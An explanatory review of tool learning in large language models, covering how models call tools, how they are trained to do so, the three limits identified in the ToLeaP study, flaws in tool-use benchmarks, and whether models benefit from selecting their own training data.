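# Open limits of tool learning in large language models: autonomy, generalisation and long tasks

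## What is tool learning, and which three limits are at issue?

Tool learning is the training or prompting of a large language model to use external programs, called tools, correctly. A language model produces text one fragment, or token, at a time by predicting what should follow the text it already has. It cannot look up an exchange rate, read a customer's account or send an email by itself, but it can write a request for another program to do so. Its tools include search engines, databases, calculators, file systems and online services that companies make available through an API, an interface through which one program requests data or an action from another.

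In *ToLeaP*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) examined the failures of 41 language models and identified three things they still did badly: choosing training data that suited them, applying their skill to unseen tools, and keeping track of facts and plans through long tasks. How a model calls a tool, and how developers train it to do so, explains why these are separate problems.

### The tool-calling loop

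Suppose a user asks an assistant whether she needs an umbrella for her meeting with Ana on 8 December. The assistant's developer has supplied two tools. Each has a tool description, made up of a name, a line or two of documentation and a list of parameters, which are the inputs a call must supply. The first tool, `find_event`, looks up a calendar entry and takes a `person` and a `date`, written as year, month, day. The second, `get_forecast`, returns an hourly weather forecast and takes a `city` and a `date`.

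The model receives the user's question along with both tool descriptions. The question doesn't give the meeting's location, so the weather tool is of no use yet, and the model writes a call to the calendar tool: `{"name": "find_event", "arguments": {"person": "Ana", "date": "2026-12-08"}}`. This call is only text. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, stresses that the model never runs anything itself. The software around the model, known as the harness, picks out the call, queries the calendar and adds the result (15:00, Lyon) to the conversation. The model then processes the whole conversation again and writes a second call, to `get_forecast`, with Lyon as the city. The harness returns a forecast of rain from 14:00 to 18:00. The model now writes an ordinary answer (yes, take an umbrella), and the loop ends because there is no further call to run.

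*Advancing Tool-Augmented Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same process in symbols. At step $t$, the model works from a context $S_t = \{I, H_t\}$, where $I$ is the initial instruction and $H_t = \{(A_1, R_1), \dots, (A_{t-1}, R_{t-1})\}$ is the history of its calls $A$ and their results $R$. The model generates $A_t$, the tool returns $R_t$, and the pair joins the history. The complete record of one attempt, from request to final answer, is called a trajectory. In this scheme, the model chooses each call after seeing the previous result instead of fixing the whole sequence in advance. The history is also the model's only record of what it has done. If step 40 depends on a file name that appeared at step 3, the model has to find that name in a long history.

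According to OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for that company's models, tool descriptions count against the limit on how much text a model can take in, and developers should aim to start with fewer than 20 tools. The guide also recommends a strict mode, which forces every call to match the parameter list. Strict mode guarantees only the form of a call, so a request for the forecast in Paris would pass even if the user had asked about Lyon.

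### Training a model to call tools

Some models can use tools with prompting alone, given good tool descriptions and perhaps an example or two. Other models, and harder tasks, need further training, for which developers have three main methods.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer collects trajectories that reached the right result and trains the model to imitate what the assistant wrote in them. *Davinci-Tool* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used 30,395 such trajectories, each containing the user's task, the visible tools, the assistant's calls, the results and the final response. The model sees the results during training but isn't trained to predict them. For the umbrella question, it would practise writing the two calls and the answer, but not the weather service's reply. Each trajectory shows one sequence of steps that worked, but not which similar sequences would have failed.

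Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, works from comparisons. A training item consists of a context $x$, a preferred continuation $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In the umbrella case the context might stop just after the calendar result. The preferred continuation would be a forecast call for Lyon, and the rejected one a forecast call for the user's home city. Training lowers the quantity

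$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to a continuation, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a weight that governs how far the model may drift from the frozen copy. The quantity falls when the preferred call gains probability, relative to the frozen copy, against the rejected one.

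Researchers have built these pairs in different ways. Chen, Wang and their co-workers used recorded searches in which a model had tried several branches. At each fork on the successful path, they paired the choice that led to success with a sibling that did not. Yuan and colleagues instead return a simulated environment to a saved state, sample alternative next moves from the model, let each run to its end, and have a program check the outcome. They then pair a move that ended in success with one that ended in failure. The second procedure gives more reliable labels, since the model in a recorded search may have abandoned a sound branch. But it can still label a good move as the worse one because of a mistake several steps later.

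In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts, and a reward determines how training adjusts it. *MATCH* (2026) contrasts this with the static imitation of SFT. The developer needs tasks and a way to score attempts, but not full worked solutions. *ToolRL* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) pairs each query with reference tool calls. An attempt gets 1 point if it has the required parts in the right order and 0 otherwise. It also gets a correctness score between −3 and 3, based on how closely its calls match the reference in tool name, parameter names and parameter values.

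In the umbrella example, the reference call is `get_forecast` with Lyon and the right date. A call can earn four points: one for the tool, one for the parameter names and one for each of the two values. The correctness score is six times the share of points earned, minus three. A perfect call scores 3, or 4 with the format point. A call with the wrong city earns three of the four points, so it scores 1.5, or 2.5 with the format point. An attempt that makes no call gets a correctness score of −3. Other reward designs are simpler or more elaborate. Among those that *MATCH* lists, one gives full reward or none depending on the outcome, and another deducts reward for unnecessary calls.

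A raw reward does not show whether an attempt was good by the model's own standards. Many RL projects deal with this through Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the mathematics paper *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt $i$ receives an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \eta}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group ($\sigma$ now being a measure of spread), and $\eta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

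Suppose four attempts at the forecast step earn rewards of 4, 4, 2.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so the two perfect calls get an advantage of about +1 and the two wrong-city calls about −1. If a weaker model's four attempts earn 2.5, −3, −3 and −3, the mean is −1.625 and the same wrong-city call gets about +1.73. Training therefore discourages that call in the first model but encourages it in the weaker one, where it is an improvement on the other attempts. If all four attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, whether it was too easy or too hard. *OR Else* (2026) makes the related point that the value of these estimates depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards.

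The method also assigns credit coarsely. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) applies GRPO to mathematical problems solved with tools, and it gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. A sensible first call is therefore penalised if the attempt later goes wrong. This might matter in an attempt with fifty calls, though it hardly matters in one with two.

### ToolBench and ToolLLaMA

Much of the research on unseen tools goes back to a dataset and a model from 2023. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, ToolBench, from RapidAPI, an online marketplace where developers offer services to other developers. They gathered 10,853 tools and removed the unreliable ones, leaving 3,451 tools with 16,464 APIs in 49 categories such as sports, finance and weather. Here a tool is a service, and an API is one of the functions it offers. The "16,000 tools" attributed to ToolBench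 in later papers, including ToLeaP, are therefore 16,000 functions of some 3,500 tools.

ChatGPT did most of the remaining work. The researchers showed it the documentation for a handful of APIs and had it invent requests that would need them. For requests that involve several tools they drew two to five from the same category or collection, because tools picked at random seldom fit into one natural request. ChatGPT then looked for a solution to each request by making real calls. When a line of calls led nowhere it could give up, return to an earlier point and try something different, a procedure that the researchers call a depth-first search-based decision tree. They kept the successful paths, 126,486 pairs of request and solution, and used them for SFT on LLaMA-2 7B, an openly available model from Meta with seven billion adjustable weights. The result was ToolLLaMA. (The failed branches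 went unused until Chen, Wang and their co-workers turned them into preference pairs.)

ToolBench is useful for studying generalisation because it divides its tests into three levels. The easiest has new requests for tools that were in the training data. The next has new tools from a category seen in training, such as an unfamiliar weather service for a model trained on other weather services. The hardest has tools from categories left out of training. At the last two levels the model must work from the new tool's documentation. Qin and colleagues tested the middle level only with requests that need a single tool, because their multi-tool training data already mixed tools within categories. In their main comparison they also gave each model the relevant APIs, leaving a separate retrieval program to find the right tool among thousands. *ToolGate* (2026) still describes ToolBench as a widely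 adopted benchmark and source of data.

### ToLeaP and its three definitions

By 2025, dozens of benchmarks, or standard test sets, existed for tool use, but most measured one part of the skill in isolation: planning the task, selecting a tool, filling in the call or composing the reply. *ToLeaP* aimed to assess the skill as a whole. Chen and colleagues examined 33 benchmarks and made seven of them runnable with a single command. Some of the others worked only with their own code, and some lacked the code or reference answers needed to rerun them. The team also collected 21 training datasets, evaluated 41 models, ranging from Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, and analysed more than 3,000 failures. From this work they identified four challenges. One concerns faults in the benchmarks themselves, and the other three are abilities that the models lacked.

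Autonomy here means the ability to find suitable material to learn from. An autonomous model can generate data by exploring, and can select data that fits its current level from its own experience or from existing datasets. A piano student does both when she chooses a sonatina slightly beyond her ability and makes an exercise out of the two bars where her left hand stumbles. Autonomy in this sense does not mean freedom from human oversight. The definition combines two different skills, making material and choosing it, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

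Generalisation is the ability to apply trained skill to unseen tools within the same category. For example, someone who has booked flights for years on one airline's website can usually manage on another's, even if the second site puts the day before the month and has the baggage options on a different page. She knows what information a booking needs and checks how to enter it on the new site. This definition corresponds to the middle level of ToolBench. It is narrower than the everyday idea of coping with any new tool, so a test on wholly unfamiliar categories goes beyond it.

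According to Chen and colleagues, long-horizon task solving requires a model to identify key clues from earlier in the task before it acts, predict what the action will do, and adjust its plan if the result is different. Someone cooking dinner for eight on Saturday does the same. The cook remembers that a guest mentioned a nut allergy on Monday and chooses a dessert without nuts. The cook also expects the sauce to thicken in ten minutes and notices if it does not. If the oven fails, the cook makes a stew instead of a roast. For a model, the clue may be as mundane as which directory it is working in after two earlier commands changed it. Chen and colleagues give the more ambitious example of achieving a top result in a Kaggle contest, an online data analysis competition.

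All three definitions use a capable human learner as the standard, but none sets a threshold, such as the number of steps at which a task becomes long or how different a tool must be to count as new. Findings about these limits therefore depend heavily on the test used.

### Models and tool use since 2025

It also depends on the model. The most detailed diagnoses in *ToLeaP* concern LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small open model, and GPT-4o. Neither is close to the leading models today, and OpenAI's guide now uses GPT-6 Astra in its examples. The 2025 failure rates describe the models of that time. The tasks have also grown longer. Chen and colleagues capped each input at 4,096 tokens, whereas the training trajectories of Yuan and colleagues average about 13,000 tokens, and those that link several simulated domains average about 20,000. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports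 that research first examined whether a model could select a tool and produce a valid call, and has since turned to coordinating many tools over long tasks.

Harnesses have changed as well. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.4 onwards can search many tools and load descriptions only when they need them. Anthropic publishes fixed descriptions for a few common tools, such as those for editing files and running shell commands, and has optimised Claude on thousands of successful trajectories that use those same descriptions. The problem of unseen tools hardly arises for these tools, but it remains for those that developers define themselves, which Anthropic says make up the vast majority of tool use.

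## How are the limits measured, and where do the tests mislead?

Chen and colleagues draw most of their evidence for the three limits from three benchmarks: the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), RoTBench and Seal-Tools. Each scores a model's output as a percentage, but they calculate it differently. A model can lose points for the layout of its answer as well as for picking the wrong tool, and a high score on single calls is weak evidence that the model can finish a user's task.

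### Comparing a call with a reference answer

BFCL's single-turn tasks give the model a request and one or more tool descriptions. According to *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a 2025 conference paper, experts selected some of the functions and users contributed others. The scoring software parses the model's call into an abstract syntax tree, a structured record of the function name, the parameters and their values, and compares it with a reference answer. In the umbrella example, the city and date could come in either order, but a call for Paris instead of Lyon would fail. Because the functions don't have to be run, the method extends easily to thousands of them.

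Some of these tasks offer a single function, some offer several of which one fits, and some need several calls at once. The irrelevance tasks offer only functions that don't help with the request, so the model should make no call. In the multi-turn part, the user makes a series of requests about a simulated system, such as a file system, and each command changes the state that the next one acts on. The software compares the system's state with the state that a reference solution produces. The multi-turn part has four sets of 200 tasks: one is plain, one leaves out a function that the model needs, one omits a parameter value, and one adds a large amount of extra material.

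According to LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks published scores, the fourth version dates from July 2025 and was still current in October 2026. It adds web search and memory under the heading of agentic tasks. The documentation of EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, puts its size at 5,106 items, and EvalScope also gives the formula for the overall score:

$$\text{Overall} = 0.4\,\text{Agentic} + 0.3\,\text{Multi-turn} + 0.1\,\text{Live} + 0.1\,\text{Non-live} + 0.1\,\text{Hallucination}$$

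Live tasks come from users, and hallucination is another name for the irrelevance test. A model that was perfect on single calls but failed everything else would score 20. One that never called a tool would score about 10, all of it from the hallucination test. Scores for the 56 model variants on LLM Reference's list range from 7.2, which is lower than a model would get by never calling a tool, to 77.5. The list does not record which harness produced the top score, so it is hard to say how much of that score is due to the model rather than the harness.

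RoTBench tests whether a model can cope when the names of tools and parameters become unreliable. It presents tasks with clean descriptions, with slight, medium and heavy noise, and with a mixture. A model earns separate scores for selecting the right tool, identifying its parameters and filling in their values. In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scores 80%, 52% and 40% respectively on the clean tasks, and 60%, 33% and 25% under heavy noise. With medium noise, though, it fills in values correctly 46% of the time, more often than with no noise. The test is small. Judging by the steps between the percentages, it has 105 clean tasks and 210 with medium noise, so the six-point gap could easily be chance.

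Seal-Tools gives partial credit. Besides checking the format, it measures precision (the share of the model's choices that are right), recall (the share of the required choices that the model makes) and F1, which combines the two. If a request needs three tools and the model calls two of them and nothing else, precision is 100%, recall is 67% and F1 is 80%, although the user's task remains unfinished. By 2025, models already had little room to improve on the test's tool-selection scores. GPT-4o and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B both have an F1 between 96% and 98% on its three sets of tasks. On BFCL's multi-turn part, GPT-4o scores 48% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 6%, a difference that doesn't show up in Seal-Tools' tool-selection scores.

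### Faults in the benchmarks

That contrast supports Chen and colleagues' claim that weak benchmarks hide the other limits. Their main complaint is that many benchmarks use simulated tools and check only whether a call looks right, so a model never has to deal with the results of its calls. They see BFCL's third version as an attempt to do better, but consider its file systems and shell commands far less varied than real tools.

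Chen and colleagues also found errors in the reference answers. After reading failed cases, they estimate that inaccurate information in the benchmark itself caused at least 10% of the failures. This share should grow as models improve. Suppose 2 tasks in 100 have a reference answer that no correct call can match. Those two tasks make up a tenth of the failures for a model that fails 20 tasks, and half for a model that fails four. The estimate is not broken down by benchmark, and because they examined failures, they would not have noticed a faulty reference answer that let a wrong answer pass.

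Some benchmarks also had faults in their settings. Seal-Tools originally capped answers at a length of 256, which cut many of them off halfway. T-Eval had a typo in the marker that closes the user's turn for LLaMA-2 models. TaskBench required such complicated output that models often failed on the format alone.

Chen and colleagues left 26 benchmarks out of the common platform. Ten worked to some extent with their own code, and the team classes the other sixteen as not currently reproducible. ToolBench depended on live RapidAPI services, and many connections failed once those services changed. Running ToolLLaMA on it took over an hour per query. MetaTool and RestBench lacked both evaluation code and reference answers, and the team got no reply to its enquiries. The team left out some of the 26 for reasons other than faults in the tests. Two involve images, which the team postponed, one reuses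 ToolBench's data, and several had software conflicts with the team's computers.

### Eighteen models with a score of zero

Many of the BFCL results in *ToLeaP* are hard to interpret. Of the 41 models, 36 have BFCL scores, and 18 of those score 0% in every category that requires a call and 100% on irrelevance. A model that judged every tool useless would produce this pattern, but so would a model whose calls the software could not read, if the software counts an unreadable call as no call.

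Chen and colleagues do not discuss the pattern, but their other results favour the second explanation. Gemma-2-9b-it, one of the eighteen, has a tool F1 of about 97% on Seal-Tools, so it can choose and call tools. Conversely, watt-tool-70B, a model specialised in tool calls, has the best multi-turn score in the BFCL results, 55.88%, yet none of its answers has a valid format on two of the three Seal-Tools sets. On the third, 0.31% do, and every tool choice in those answers is correct. The original ToolLLaMA, built on LLaMA-2, scores zero on BFCL's calls and under 4% on Seal-Tools. On RoTBench, which uses the call format that ToolLLaMA learned in training, it fills in values correctly on 35% of clean tasks, slightly ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These results strongly suggest a failure to parse the answers, but confirming it would require the raw outputs.

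It affects at least one of the paper's conclusions. Chen and colleagues write that models trained to reason at length, such as QwQ-32B, Marco-o1 and Skywork-o1, struggle to produce precise tool calls. All three are among the eighteen. But on Seal-Tools, Marco-o1 has a tool F1 of about 96%. QwQ-32B gives a validly formatted answer more than 80% of the time, and 97% to 99% of the tools it names are correct. Skywork-o1 does much worse, and QwQ-32B's RoTBench scores are low too, so the conclusion may be partly right, but the BFCL zeros don't support it.

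The team's quality check could have missed this, because the team accepted a benchmark as reproduced once the results for at least two models came within 5% of the published ones, regardless of the results for the other models. The overall scores are also inconsistent. Ministral-8B has the same 0% and 100% on the expert-written tasks as the eighteen models, but its overall score there is 39%, while theirs is zero. The problem does not affect the two models that the paper diagnoses in detail. LLaMA-3.1-8B gets about 85% on the expert-written single-turn calls, and GPT-4o gets 88%.

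### Did the models see the whole conversation?

Chen and colleagues capped each input at 4,096 tokens and mention no exception for multi-turn runs. If the harness truncated longer conversations to fit, an early fact such as a directory name could have been removed before the model needed it. An annotator would then record a missing key clue, the category that holds most of the multi-turn failures, and blame the model for forgetting something that was no longer in its input.

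The scores are mixed evidence on whether the harness discarded most of the conversation. When extra material is added to the tasks, watt-tool-70B's success rate falls from 67.5% to 55.5%, and that of ToolACE-2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for tool use, falls from 49.5% to 41%. Scores this high would be unlikely if most of the conversation were missing. But Qwen2.5-32B falls from 25.5% to 6.5% and LLaMA-3.1-8B from 10% to 2.5%. A cap would produce such drops, but so would poor handling of long inputs. The cap appears in a description of the software that ran open models on the team's own processors, so it may never have applied to GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's servers. GPT-4o's results are therefore safer evidence about long tasks than those of LLaMA-3.1-8B, which the cap may have affected.

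Chen and colleagues describe annotating failures on 200 examples, on which they report accuracies of 6.88% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and 47.62% for GPT-4o. Neither figure is a whole number of tasks out of 200, but they match 55 and 381 tasks out of 800, the full multi-turn part. The accuracies and the annotated failures therefore probably come from different samples.

### What later audits found

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on the failures of language-model agents, covering 19 benchmarks. It merges more than sixty categories of error from these papers into six groups: faulty tool calls, planning failures, decline over long tasks, poor coordination between agents, safety failures, and problems with the measurements.

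Like BFCL's creators, they report that the best models handle single calls well but do worse when a task requires keeping track of a changing state or deciding whether to call a tool at all. They also report that the way a model receives its tools affects the result. On tasks that offer several functions, models in a dedicated function-calling mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 times with ordinary prompts.

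Partial scores can overstate a model's ability to complete a whole task. In TravelPlanner, a model must plan a journey of several days that meets many conditions at once. Only 0.6% of GPT-4's plans met all the conditions, though it met individual ones far more often. Later reasoning models reached about 10%, and the best system that combined such a model with external checking programs reached about 65%.

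The synthesis identifies three faults that raise scores: test questions that had leaked into training data, test suites too lax to catch wrong solutions, and tasks that revealed their own answers. The faults that Chen and colleagues describe lower scores, so no single adjustment would correct a published figure. The synthesis is presented as a narrative synthesis, not a systematic review. It included only papers that analysed errors or questioned a benchmark's validity, so they would be expected to agree in finding failures. Many of the figures also describe models that have since been replaced.

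### Checking the finished work

A stricter approach is to check what the tool calls changed, regardless of how they were worded. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) does this using ThinkingBox, a test environment from Microsoft, and 507 tasks from retail, travel, car insurance, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consultancy. The companies and their records are fictitious. In each task, a model talks to a simulated customer or employee, consults a policy of roughly 950 to 3,700 words, and works with about 30 tools that read or change a database.

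In one type of task, an employee asks for enrolment in the onboarding courses she still has to take. The model must look up the courses she already has, add the missing ones and leave the support ticket open until she completes them. When the conversation ends, the software compares the database with the one correct final state. A duplicate enrolment or a closed ticket fails the task even if every call was valid and the reply was polite. In symbols, the verdict is

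$$V = \prod_{i=1}^{m} c_i, \qquad c_i \in \{0, 1\}$$

where each $c_i$ is one check, so a single failed check makes the whole product zero. The order of the calls does not matter, and neither does an error that the model notices and repairs. Matching against a reference call could penalise a sound alternative route and pass a call that came before a necessary confirmation.

Some requirements can't be checked from the database. In Microsoft's example, a hotel agent must tell a guest that her room preference depends on availability. For these requirements, a second language model reads the reply and answers one narrow question, such as whether it says the preference is not guaranteed. Only 30 of the 507 tasks have such a check. On the other 477, a model that makes the right change but misdescribes it to the customer still passes. Because each task needs a single correct database state, Li and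 colleagues also had to leave out work with several defensible outcomes.

Call-matching can miss some kinds of failure. For o3-pro, a 2025 OpenAI model, 28% of failed attempts included a change that went through but left the wrong result, for example because it altered the wrong record. The average across 14 models is 10%. About 80% of failures began with a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the model did not recover, a situation that cannot arise in a test that never runs the tools.

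### One success and twenty successes

Li and colleagues ran every task twenty times, restoring the database before each attempt. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, pass@20 is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in twenty attempts, and pass^20 is the share that it solves all twenty times.

If a model has a 90% chance of success on a task, and its attempts are independent, the chance of twenty successes in a row is

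$$0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$$

or about 12%. For an even chance of twenty in a row, the model would need to succeed 96.6% of the time. But an average of 90% can also come from a model that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth, and its pass^20 would be 90%. A single-attempt score cannot distinguish the two models. A company could put the second one to work on the nine kinds of task it can do. With the first, no task would be safe to leave unchecked.

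Real models fall in between. The last column below, calculated from the other two, is the average success rate on the tasks that the model did not solve every time.

| Model | Single attempt (pass@1) | All twenty attempts (pass^20) | Average on the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 47.53% | about 36% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 17.60% | about 48% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.70% | 10.93% | about 46% |

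Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by nine points on single attempts and by thirty on consistent success. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89.35% of the tasks at least once, but on nearly four tasks in five it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A high pass@20, the share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts, is valuable when a program can test each result and discard the bad ones, as with some coding tasks, but it is of little use for refunds, because a wrong refund goes out before it can be discarded.

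On single attempts, GPT-5.4 scores 65.36%, within the margin of error of Claude Opus 5. *The test your agent never took*, an article by the evaluation company LayerLens, reports an earlier result from the same benchmark in which the leading model passed 65.36% of tasks on a single attempt but only 25.25% when tasks were repeated. If that model was GPT-5.4, as the matching figure suggests, the two models score about the same on one attempt but differ by almost a factor of two over twenty.

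Some of the variation comes from the simulated customer, played by GPT-5.4-mini, which words its replies differently each time. It always cooperates and, unlike real customers, never changes its mind. An automatic audit flagged about 6% of its follow-up messages as containing unsupported or contradictory claims, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flags they checked. Li and colleagues set reasoning effort to medium and limited each response to 4,096 tokens, so the results may understate what the models can do. These harness settings may partly explain why GPT-6 Astra scored seven points below the older GPT-5.4.

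Few benchmarks run each task more than once. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) argues that most benchmarks ignore the randomness in a model's output, and LayerLens cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, of which only 16% included any statistical test of their scores. Chen and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, to zero. This makes a result easier to reproduce but doesn't measure how often a model that solved a task once would solve it again under normal use.

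## Does a model learn more from training data it picks for itself?

The most useful tasks for training a model are those it solves on some attempts and fails on others. It learns little from tasks it always solves, and tasks far beyond its ability give it no successes to learn from. The useful tasks differ between models and change as a model improves, so no fixed dataset suits every model. Chen and colleagues conclude that models should select their own training data, but their experiments don't establish that this works for tool use, mainly because they didn't compare it with picking data at random. Better-controlled evidence comes from medical questions and a computer game.

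### Why the value of an example depends on the learner

Suppose a model solves a task with probability $p$, and each attempt scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average score is $p$, and the variance, which measures how much the attempts differ from one another, is

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

The value of $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's success rate, peaks at 0.25 when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. At $p = 0.95$ it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the peak.

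The variance matters directly in GRPO, where a group of attempts with equal rewards teaches the model nothing. With $n$ independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one success and at least one failure is

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$$

For eight attempts, this is about 99% at $p = 0.5$ but only 34% at $p = 0.95$ or $p = 0.05$. At those two values, about two groups in three leave the model unchanged after eight complete attempts, which wastes a lot of computation if each attempt involves fifty tool calls. Sixteen attempts would raise the 34% to 56% but double the computation.

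Once a group of attempts includes both successes and failures, the balance between them matters less. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, which magnifies the advantage of a rare success. In a group of eight with one success, the absolute values of the advantages add up to 5.3, compared with 8 for an even split. A hard task therefore still provides about two-thirds of the training signal, and most of the lost signal comes from groups in which every attempt earns the same reward. Partial credit can restore the signal in some of those groups. For example, the reward that Qian and colleagues designed for partly correct calls can give different scores to two failed attempts.

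The number of mixed groups varies greatly between models. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models to predict whether they could solve a question. Before training, they had each model make the prediction 16 times per question and looked for questions on which it gave both answers. Of 2,260 mathematics questions, 183 met this condition for Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and 1,832 did for OLMo2-7B, so the same dataset gave OLMo2-7B ten times as many useful starting points. Yang and colleagues first trained Qwen3-4B on its 183 questions, then moved to the full set once its predictions had become more varied.

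This argument needs adjusting for SFT, where the developer supplies a correct answer, so the model can learn from a task it would never have solved by itself. The relevant quantity is the loss, which measures how improbable the reference answer is under the model. A low loss means the model would have written nearly the same thing anyway. A high loss may come from a skill the model lacks, an unfamiliar format or a mistake in the reference answer. Chen and colleagues also warn that training on examples that are too complex can lead a model to hallucinate.

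### A hundred times more data

To test how much the choice of data matters, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what they describe as 33 datasets, though elsewhere in the paper they report obtaining only 21 of 33 candidate training sets. They compared it with ToolACE-8B, the same model trained only on ToolACE, a set of tool-calling examples from 2024. The larger collection held about 100 times as much data but improved performance by only 5%.

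The scores were also unstable. On Seal-Tools and RoTBench, they rose from 58.58% to 68.47% during SFT, dropped to 62.39% and recovered to about 68.42%. Adding more data late in training consistently lowered them. Chen and colleagues infer that the collection mixes helpful examples with harmful ones. That is plausible, though conflicting call formats or dataset order could produce the same pattern. The six-point drop is larger than the 5% advantage being measured, so the size of that advantage depends heavily on when training stopped.

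The comparison is better evidence for careful curation than for autonomy, because people chose ToolACE. ToolACE's benefits also depend on the test. On BFCL's expert-written irrelevance tasks, where the model should make no call, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scores 54% and ToolACE-8B scores 93%. On RoTBench's clean tasks, ToolACE-8B fills in values correctly more often than the original model (28% against 17%) but picks the right tool less often (41% against 65%). On API-Bank, another benchmark of tool calls, ToolACE-8B scores 2.5% and the original model scores 44.5%. The drop is so large that a clash of output formats is a likely cause. Training on a dataset may therefore make a model better at one kind of call and worse at another.

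Chen and colleagues then gave the model some control over its learning. It attempted tasks from the openly available part of ToolACE and assessed its own failures. After a failure, it used its earlier experience to decide whether to try again or skip the task. The team trained the model with DPO, using the original answers as positive examples and its failed attempts as negative ones. The resulting model was 3% better than ToolACE-8B, and they judged it comparable to the model trained on 100 times more data.

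This procedure changes too much at once to show that selection caused the gain. ToolACE-8B learned by imitating correct answers, whereas the new model also learned which of its own answers to avoid. Each pair contained a mistake the model had actually made, which could help even if the tasks were chosen at random. The change of training method may well account for most of the gain. In Chen and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO, DPO took 80 steps to reach the performance that SFT reached after 100,000. Isolating the effect of selection would have required a second DPO run with the same number of tasks, chosen at random, and failures collected in the same way.

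### Training on examples that the model rated itself

A separate experiment comes closer to testing selection. Chen and colleagues drew random examples from each dataset and asked a model to rate each one from 0 to 10 on whether it believed it could produce the reference answer. They then trained the model with SFT on the examples that scored 5 or more. They propose repeating the cycle, with the improved model rating a new batch each time.

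They tried this with three Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B and scored them on five BFCL categories: single calls, choosing between functions, several calls at once, the last two combined, and irrelevance. The table's last column gives the average over the same categories for the instruction-tuned version of each model, calculated from the paper's main results.

| Model | Baseline | After training on self-rated data | Instruction-tuned version in the main results |
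|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 75.82% | 56.35% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.92% | 73.28% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.38% | 85.02% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.54% | 64.02% | 78.6% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that self-selection helps once a model is capable enough to judge the data. Their results fit this conclusion, since the two smaller models got worse and the two larger ones got better, but most of the apparent benefit comes from the Llama model. Its score rose from 34.5% to 74.5% in the category that requires both choosing among functions and making several calls, and the paper's claim of improvements of up to 40% is based on this result.

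Llama's baseline is oddly low. The publicly available instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averages 78.6% on the same categories, more than 14 points above the model trained on self-rated data. The experiment may have started from the raw model, before Meta had trained it to follow instructions. If so, almost any set of tool-calling examples might have produced a large gain just by teaching the model what a call looks like. The model trained on self-rated data also remained poor at recognising when no tool was suitable, with an irrelevance score of 10.83%, up from 4.86%.

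The Qwen baselines are within about two points of the instruction-tuned versions, so they give a fairer picture. The 7B model gained 2.6 points on average. In the three categories with 200 tasks each, it got two, one and six more answers right. Part of the remaining gain comes from irrelevance, where the comparison is questionable because the trained and baseline models may have been scored on different sets of tasks. The trained models' irrelevance scores all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 240, the size of the expert-written set, but the baseline scores don't.

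Chen and colleagues report no comparison with a random subset of equal size, which would have helped to settle the question. They also don't report how many examples each model kept, so the models may have trained on very different amounts of data. They attribute the smaller models' losses to excessive caution, because these models rated too many useful examples as too difficult for them. However, a shortage of examples alone is unlikely to push a model 19 points below its baseline. The 1.5B model's irrelevance score fell from 62.68% to 35.83%, as would be expected if it had selected few examples where the right response was to make no call.

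Chen and colleagues argue that very simple examples offer little room for improvement, but their rating rule sets only a lower limit. An example always passes if the model gives it a 10, the highest rating of its own ability to do the task. Such examples might still be worth keeping in a collection with many faulty ones, because a model is unlikely to give a high rating to an example with a garbled answer. The rule would then be removing bad data more than matching data to ability. It also depends on the accuracy of the ratings, which the team did not compare with the model's actual success on the same examples.

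### Do models know what they can do?

Yang and colleagues made that comparison, though not with tools. They had each model attempt every question five times, and labelled a question solvable if the model answered correctly at least once in mathematics, or at least three times in multiple-choice science, where guessing is easier. They then gave the model the question afresh, and it had to decide, before answering, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger model.

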